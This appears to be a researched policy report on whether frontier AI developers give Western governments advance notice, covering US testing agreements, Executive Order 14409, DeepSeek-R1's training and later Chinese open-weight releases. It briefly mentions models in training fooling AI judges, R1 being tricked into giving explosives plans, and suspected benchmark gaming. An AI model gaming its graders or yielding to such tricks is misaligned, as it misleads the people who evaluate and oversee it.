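# Frontier AI releases by developers who give Western governments no advance notice

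## Which developers tell governments before they release a frontier model?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Only a few companies can build one, and some of them let a government examine a new model before its public release. US officials have announced such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They have not announced any with Chinese developers or with several other Western companies that build advanced models. A government might not learn what those companies' models can do until they are released to the public.

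Advance notice is information about a model, or access to it, that a developer gives a government before release. A notice arrangement is a signed agreement, voluntary framework or law that sets the terms for this notice. An outside developer is one that gives no Western government advance notice under any such arrangement.

The importance of advance notice depends a good deal on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor how customers use the model, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer can't recall those copies, whatever anyone later learns about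 the model's abilities. So a government has only the days before release to act on a warning while an open-weight model is still in one place.

### What a government receives

At a minimum, a developer can tell officials that a model is coming, roughly when, and what the company's own tests have found. Officials can use that to free up staff or to warn the people who run banks and power grids, but they are relying on the company's account without verifying it.

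Access is more useful because government evaluators can run the model on tasks of their own choosing and may find something that the company missed or never looked for. A commercial model normally refuses to help someone break into a network, and an evaluator who sees only refusals learns little about how well the model could do it. Developers therefore often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the AI testing body of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the US Commerce Department.

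Under the agreements that NIST has announced, the government tests models and comments on them, but it cannot veto a release, and the company decides what to do about the comments.

### The agreements with the testing institutes

The American arrangements began on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Each memorandum set up access for the institute to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to research with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and to suggest safety improvements to their models. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so either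 company could withdraw.

Earlier, in June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise was voluntary. Later that year the government set up its own testing body, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released.

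The American agreements survived a change of president, even though President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation, on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. It stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, as NIST (2025) told its advisers. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

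A jump in AI models' hacking ability pushed the administration towards more testing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, from May 2026, traced the shift to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find software flaws unusually quickly and that the company had withheld from the public over safety concerns. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. White House officials were already briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for government vetting of new models, and some officials wanted the government to have first access to them but no power to block their release.

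On 5 May 2026, in the middle of those talks, NIST announced agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That total includes assessments of models already on the market, and NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release.

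NIST also didn't specify a number of days in either its 2024 or 2026 announcement, so "before release" could mean two months or a few hours. Nor did it say which models count as "major," the word it used in 2024.

CAISI has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The body's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The older name is still on most of the documents relevant here, including its agreements with developers. Much as before, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and conducts unclassified testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

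CAISSI's position is weaker than its duties might suggest. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026 carried by ABC News, described it as having no permanent head and having stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the reporter that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A few weeks earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

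### Executive Order 14409

The second American arrangement runs alongside the CAISI agreements and puts different people in charge. It is set out in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns the defence of government computers, but Section 3 deals with new models.

In that section Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to build two things. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The first thing is a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model past the threshold can become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National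 Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The director of NIST is consulted on building the system but has no named role in deciding which models it covers, even though NIST houses the body that holds the agreements with developers.

The second thing is a voluntary framework, through which a developer would be able to:

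1. ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

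The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although they are often described as a period before public release. If a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public gets the model. But 30 days is a maximum and there is no minimum, so a company that handed the model over on 29 September would also be within the terms. A company that released directly to the public would have no date to count back from, at least in the order itself.

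The threshold is also narrower than the phrase "frontier model" implies, because the benchmark in the order measures only cyber capability. A model could be the best in the world at designing pathogens and still not meet the threshold. CAISI's testing covers biological and chemical risks, which is one reason the older agreements still matter.

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory scheme under which developers would need a government licence, clearance or permit to build a new AI model or make it available. Developers don't have to take part or get permission to release a model. However, the clause only denies officials a new power under section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned soon after the signing that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard if most large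 companies join. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the outcome a "de facto" licensing system.

The order has no nationality test, and Section 3 refers only to "AI developers", so a French or Chinese company could in principle apply. Ropes & Gray pointed out a problem with this: a foreign company would be handing its model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret evaluation.

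### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House has kept it secret. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended, or heard about, staff-level meetings with industry on 4 August 2026.

According to Axios's *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. A model must meet all three conditions, but Axios's sources said the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions, which makes the test results more relevant to what the public will get but leaves less time to act on them.

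During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who has used it. Officials from several parts of the administration participate in the review, and no single office is in charge.

Open models are exempt. Axios's sources added that a line in the framework explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. The exemption depends on how a company releases a model, regardless of what the model can do. Two models with identical hacking skills would be treated differently if one had private weights and the other had published weights, even though nobody can withdraw the published one. An American company with a CAISI agreement could publish the weights of its best model and owe the government nothing under the framework, although the agreement might still apply.

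Officials presented the exemption as provisional. At the same August meetings, they told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, citing people familiar with the discussion. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether they have since done so, because the document is secret. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. The August accounts remain the best available description, so the exemption is only the last known position.

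Efforts to get the text have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request on 7 August and then sued, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September CBS News reported that the document was still hidden. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement over the request that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

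The government's letter of 30 October came with a list of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Seven pages is short for a document that has to define coverage, security, access and the choice of partners, which fits the complaint some people in the industry made to Mitchell that they had received little guidance.

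The secrecy of the White House's AI framework makes it hard to work out which developers notify which governments. Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and companies not invited to the August meetings did not know what the framework required. Allied governments were in much the same position. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner; the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Conner asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the models the NSA considers most dangerous.

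### Who is inside and who is outside

The table shows where developers stand as of December 2026, based on public evidence. "Inside" means that NIST has announced an agreement covering access before release.

| Developer | Home country | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Inside | Agreement of August 2024, later renegotiated (NIST, MeriTalk); attended the August 2026 framework briefing (Mitchell) |
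| Anthropic | US | Inside | As for OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | Inside | Agreement of May 2026 (NIST); Google attended the framework briefing (Mitchell) |
| Microsoft | US | Inside | Agreement of May 2026 (NIST) |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | US | Inside | Agreement of May 2026 (NIST) |
| Meta | US | No arrangement announced | Absent from both NIST announcements; signed the September 2026 accord, which has no reported notice terms |
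| Nvidia | US | No arrangement announced | Absent from both NIST announcements; staff joined the framework meetings (Axios); signed the accord |
| Reflection AI | US | No arrangement announced | Absent from both NIST announcements |
| Mistral | France | No arrangement announced | Absent from both NIST announcements |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | China | Outside | Absent from both NIST announcements; their open-weight models fall under the framework's exemption |

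The xAI row may soon need another name. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported that Elon Musk has said SpaceXAI will change its name again to match the president's new vocabulary.

The four Western companies in the middle of the table are harder to classify than the Chinese ones, because the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that a company gives no notice. A company could brief officials privately, or could have joined the framework without anyone saying so, since the list of participants is as secret as the text. Nvidia, best known for chips, is also one of the leading American developers of open-weight models, and its staff were present when officials went through the framework. Its open models would nonetheless be exempt from the framework as officials described it. Reflection AI, a startup that set out to build open-weight frontier models, would be exempt on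 the same ground for any model whose weights it publishes. So would Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its models, although as a European company it also has duties under EU law.

The heads of Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but none of its reported terms calls for companies to tell the government about a model before release. Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president also signed. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. All four report to the company or its directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns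 day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers don't tell Western governments before a release. They have no announced agreement with CAISI. They also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so the framework, as sources described it in August, would exclude those models even if a Chinese company wanted to take part. Z.ai released one of them, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, two weeks after Trump signed the order. CAISI has assessed that model, but without an agreement like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

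## What did governments know before DeepSeek-R1 appeared?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and no public record shows that it told any Western government beforehand. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. British and American officials had tested o1 before its release, but they got R1 at the same time as everyone else, when DeepSeek published the weights.

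Governments could have known that a model like R1 was coming, because DeepSeek had been publishing its methods for a year and had put a preview of R1 online two months before its release. It is harder to say whether anyone in government drew that conclusion, because whatever intelligence agencies wrote about DeepSeek is classified.

### The year before R1

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Chinese media ran glowing profiles of the startup in its first year and described its plans to build AGI (AI that matches people at almost any mental task).

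In January 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on its own version of "mixture of experts", a design that saves computing by using only part of the model for each piece of text. Google had used the same idea for translation in 2020. For that reason *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, says the design of DeepSeek's later models did not come out of the blue, though it acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. DeepSeek tried the design in V2, a 2024 model, and kept it for V3. In 2024 its researchers also published the algorithm they later used to train R1.

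DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its chat website in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. People could try DeepSeek's preview but couldn't download it.

DeepSeek then released V3 and its weights in late December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models. It also says that V3 outscored o1-preview on one set of maths problems, although V3 doesn't write out long chains of working. The report partly credits V3's training, in which DeepSeek used a model from the "DeepSeek-R1 series" to teach it to reason. A careful reader would therefore have known, weeks before R1's release, that R1 existed and was already good enough to improve one of the strongest open-weight models.

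R1 came out on the day of President Trump's inauguration. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and redistribute the model freely. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) noted that the release took nearly a week to reach the Western media. By Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's app store. The next day, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

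Investors worried that developers might need far fewer Nvidia chips than expected. But they were reacting to a model that had been public for a week and a cost figure that had been public for a month.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, which had learned to predict text by training on a huge collection of web pages and e-books. It then applied reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns to repeat the attempts that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The experimental one, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

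For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them. The program compared final answers to maths problems with known solutions, and for programming tasks it could run the code against a set of tests. The model also earned credit for putting its working and its answer in the right places. Nobody scored the reasoning itself, and DeepSeek avoided using another AI model as the judge because models in training tend to find ways of fooling such judges.

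The algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", measures how much better or worse the answer scored than the group average. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model keep training stable. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so the method works best on problems that the base model already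 solves some of the time.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model produced more than five million answers in total. The answers grew longer, and the model more often rechecked its work and tried other approaches. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway through its working. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages, again starting from the V3 base:

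1. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

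R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. Most of its skill at competition maths had already come from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The later training stages made the model much more pleasant to use and better at programming.

### Why there was little for an outsider to see

The R1-Zero run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 took about another 80 hours on the same number. Preparing the training data used a further 5,000 chip-hours. The total was roughly 147,000 chip-hours, against 2.788 million for V3, so turning V3 into a reasoning model added only about 5% to the computing used to train it. DeepSeek gave these figures in a revised version of the R1 paper, months after the release.

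Training V3 had taken about two months on 2,048 H800 chips. A government might hope to notice a project of that size from chip purchases or a data centre's power use. The R1 runs used a quarter as many chips for less than twelve days. DeepSeek already had the chips, so it didn't have to buy or build anything new, and a set of maths problems with known answers is easy to assemble without attracting attention.

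V3 was the visible warning. Guo and colleagues concluded that base models already have a lot of hidden potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing can bring it out. On that view, an analyst who saw a strong base model in December should have expected a strong reasoning model soon afterwards, even if no one could observe the training.

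### What the cost figures leave out

The figure of about $5.6 million is for V3, although people often quote it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. At the same rate, the extra training for R1-Zero and R1 would cost just under $300,000.

These prices cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips by the hour. The R1 hours also exclude DeepSeek's earlier trials on A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

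DeepSeek probably had many more chips than it used for V3. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 20,000 chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H800. That is about ten times the number used for V3. Though an outsider's estimate, it is a better guide to what a rival would need than the cost of one successful run.

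DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' models without paying for them. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said DeepSeek had not included them deliberately.

None of this makes the published figure of $5.6 million false. DeepSeek did train V3 with a modest amount of computing, and it had said in December what the figure excluded. But a newcomer with only that much money could not have repeated the work, and officials who took the figure for DeepSeek's total budget would have overestimated how many developers could.

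### What American officials knew and said

The closest thing to a warning on record came from OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, said in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and that DeepSeek caught up about five months later.

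On that account, the officials had roughly the right date. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected that the first lab to catch up would be Chinese. This is OpenAI's own description of its forecast, given after the event, and it may flatter the company a little. If the November preview counts as catching up, OpenAI's lead was closer to ten weeks.

Others also said that Washington had expected a longer lead over China. Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who studies intelligence, said in July 2025 that Washington had thought the US was "really far ahead" in language models. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations described the same assumption. Neither was reporting what a particular agency had written.

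Two days before R1 came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's outgoing national security adviser, gave an urgent interview about AI and China. He said that the next few years would determine which country prevailed and that progress now came in months rather than years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The article doesn't mention DeepSeek, but this is only weak evidence that Sullivan was unaware of R1, since he could not have discussed classified reporting with journalists.

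The new administration's first public response came after the market fall. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, told reporters on 28 January that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, and that Trump saw DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" for the American industry. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) also quoted her as saying that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed the technology. The administration appeared as unprepared as investors, according to Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). But it had been in office for only a week, and it had an obvious political reason to present DeepSeek as an inherited problem.

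Some members of Congress were still unsure what DeepSeek had built. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" By then, anyone with enough hardware had been able to test this for more than a week. Other members were ready with policies. The Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for tighter controls on chip exports, and that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end American cooperation with China on AI.

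There is almost no public evidence of what the intelligence agencies knew. The Cipher Brief's opinion writer pointed to reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, so parts of the national security establishment had at least heard of it. On 10 February 2025, four senators wrote to the Defense Department to ask how many of its employees had connected to Chinese servers through the app (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Leads Bipartisan Inquiry Into Chinese DeepSeek on Pentagon Devices*, 2025). But the employees' use of the chatbot does not show that anyone had assessed it, and they may have told nobody about it.

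The same writer noted that senior officials from both administrations said they were surprised, and inferred that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That is plausible, but the public record would look the same if an agency had written a good report that senior officials never read or didn't believe.

### What British ministers said

British ministers were calmer, at least in public. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the podcast The News Agents that the government was "excited" by DeepSeek, and left people to decide for themselves whether to use it. Feryal Clark, another technology minister, said that she would not download the app herself but that the UK would monitor developments, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

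Questions in Parliament were more pointed, but the answers revealed little. On 28 January a member of the House of Lords asked what the government knew about DeepSeek's links to the Chinese Communist Party and its possible military uses. The answer of 10 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), began by calling the use of DeepSeek "a personal choice". On 26 February Lord Vallance answered another question, about the risk to national security. He said that the AI Security Institute tests advanced systems "wherever they come from", but his reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025), contains no finding about DeepSeek.

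Kyle came closer than any other minister to admitting surprise when he said that February that DeepSeek had shown "just how sudden, how unpredictable" innovation could be (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He was speaking about technology in general and did not say what his department had expected, and no published British document settles that question.

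### What kind of surprise was it?

People who call R1 a surprise may mean that DeepSeek gave no notice, that nobody forecast the model from public evidence, or that nobody was ready to assess it. These failures have different remedies, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The evidence that DeepSeek gave Western governments no advance notice of R1 is strong, though it is mostly that no American or British official has said that DeepSeek warned them. The November preview showed that a model was coming, but it was a poor substitute for notice. Officials had no release date, could use the preview only through DeepSeek's website, and had no version to run on their own computers.

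Even brief notice would have helped. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the US institute tested R1 within a week of its release. With a week's notice and early access to the weights, it could have had results on release day. Those results would have reached an administration that was leaving office that day, but they could at least have answered Warner's question.

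The record is mixed on whether observers foresaw DeepSeek's success. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that "keen analysts" had monitored the company's early development and that scientists around the world knew some of its methods, but that the broader American debate did not anticipate its success. SemiAnalysis had already published several articles on DeepSeek's abilities. A writer in The Cipher Brief added that intelligence analysts could have found the company by following Chinese policy, because Hangzhou, where it is based, runs China's largest program of computing subsidies for AI developers, worth up to about $34 million a year.

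Some of these signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were developing powerful open models, and many of them had ambitious founders, local subsidies and admiring press. An analyst who recognised DeepSeek as a serious company still could not have predicted from the subsidies that it would match o1 by January.

The signs that R1 was coming were much stronger in the last two months before its release. By the end of December, DeepSeek had shown a working preview, published the algorithm, released the base model and named R1 in a technical report. This was enough for an analyst to reasonably forecast an open-weight reasoning model within months, and OpenAI privately estimated a similar date. Close observers are therefore right that R1 should not have been a technical surprise by January. But an analyst who forecast the model exactly could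 easily have failed to predict the market fall.

There is no public evidence that either government made such a forecast. One may have done so and kept it secret, but if so, the forecast had no visible effect on what ministers and officials said in the last week of January.

American testers had the staff and methods to start assessing DeepSeek-R1 within days. But according to a former State Department official, the results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The official saw this from inside the government but also wants Washington to test Chinese models more often, so the account is not neutral.

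Without published results, officials focused on the app, which was easier to judge. Semafor's *US raises DeepSeek security concerns* (2025) reports that the US Navy barred its members from using the app over security and ethical concerns. That was a sensible precaution for an app that sends data to Chinese servers, but someone who downloads the weights and runs R1 on an American computer sends nothing to China. Testing was still needed to find out what a person could do with that copy.

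The version of the R1 paper that officials had in January lacked the safety evaluation that DeepSeek later added. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues warned that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken its safeguards. They rated its built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

Britain's readiness is harder to judge. It set up its institute partly to reduce the shock of rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and Vallance's answer implies that the institute was willing to test Chinese systems. It may have tested R1 privately. But the former State Department official wrote that the institute's published work covered only American systems until 2026, and that the first Chinese model it gave a standalone assessment was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, about a year and a half after R1.

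## Which later releases came without notice, and how near the frontier were they?

Between November 2025 and November 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released a series of open-weight models that came close to the best American ones. As with R1, the evidence that Western governments got no notice is mostly the absence of any public report that they did. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) said the institute would run its usual tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the public could download it, which also suggests that it had no early access.

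Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and another developer's model matching it. In April 2026, for example, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so V4 lagged by about that long. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the American method. Other estimates cover only hacking, including those in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published for the research group Epoch AI, and in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest British estimate.

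| Model | Developer | Launch | Weights | Lag at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | Same day | No figure in months; behind GPT-5 (August 2025) on hacking and software tasks (CAISI) |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | February 2026 | No official estimate |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | Same day | About 8 months overall (CAISI); 5 months on short hacking tasks (UK AISI) |
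| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Same day | About 6 months overall and 4 on hacking (CAISI); 4 to 7 on hacking (UK AISI) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Promised by 27 July | No figure in months; ahead of GLM-5.2 on hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | After the launch | 6 to 7 months on hacking (Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Level with a June 2026 model on hacking, so about 4 months (UK AISI) |

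Moonshot switched to staged release with K3, offering the model through its own service first and promising the weights within 11 days. It did the same with K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed 12 days after launch, and Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3. During such a gap, the public can use the model, but the developer still controls the weights and can change its mind about publishing them.

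The licences differ too. Anyone may download, use and modify DeepSeek V4, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence named after the model instead of a standard one like the MIT licence that DeepSeek chose for R1. These terms matter to a company that wants to build a product, but they offer little protection against criminals, who can ignore them.

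The table leaves out some lesser releases, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro overtook both in October, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Z.ai's next large release, GLM-5.5, had been expected in November but might not arrive until 2027, according to a summary beside EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

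### Two quiet releases

Kimi K2 Thinking attracted much less attention than R1. In the month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as R1 had in its first month. CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

K2 Thinking scored 93% on a set of problems from a Stanford maths contest, slightly above GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. It also trailed Anthropic's Opus 4, which was already about half a year old, on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks and its software repair test. Later Chinese models similarly did well on questions with short answers and worse on agentic tasks, in which a model has to work through many steps with software tools.

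DeepSeek V4 attracted more attention, partly because people had waited more than a year for a successor to R1, but the reaction was muted. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Chris McGuire wrote that V4 was probably the best open model but did not show China closing the gap. DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both announced the same month, had just advanced the frontier.

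### The Kimi K3 launch

The later release most like R1 was Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, on the eve of a major AI conference in Shanghai. The model surprised the American technology industry, the Associated Press reported the next day (O'Brien, 2026).

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest version of DeepSeek V4. Like DeepSeek's models, it is a mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot also changed how the model keeps track of earlier text, which reduced the computing resources needed to process long documents, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

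Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the two strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat every other model it had tested, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic had released only months earlier. The claim soon got some outside support when K3 topped a ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) by Arena, a platform for evaluating AI systems. O'Brien quoted Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year" and that it marked the moment when open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones.

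That went further than Moonshot had. It also relied on one ranking for one kind of programming, on the day after the launch.

Moonshot's demonstrations were harder to judge. In one, K3 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip, and Moonshot reported that the compiler matched or beat two widely used alternatives on its tests. In another, K3 worked alone for 48 hours to design a chip that could run a tiny AI model. A developer could use such skills to speed up its own AI research. But Clark noted in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot did not say it had put any of this work into production.

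Clark also thought that K3 seemed brittle and suspected "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to score well on well-known tests at the expense of other abilities. This was only an impression, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. Clark still took the release seriously, arguing that publishing K3's weights would undermine the assumption behind most AI policy that a few companies control the strongest models.

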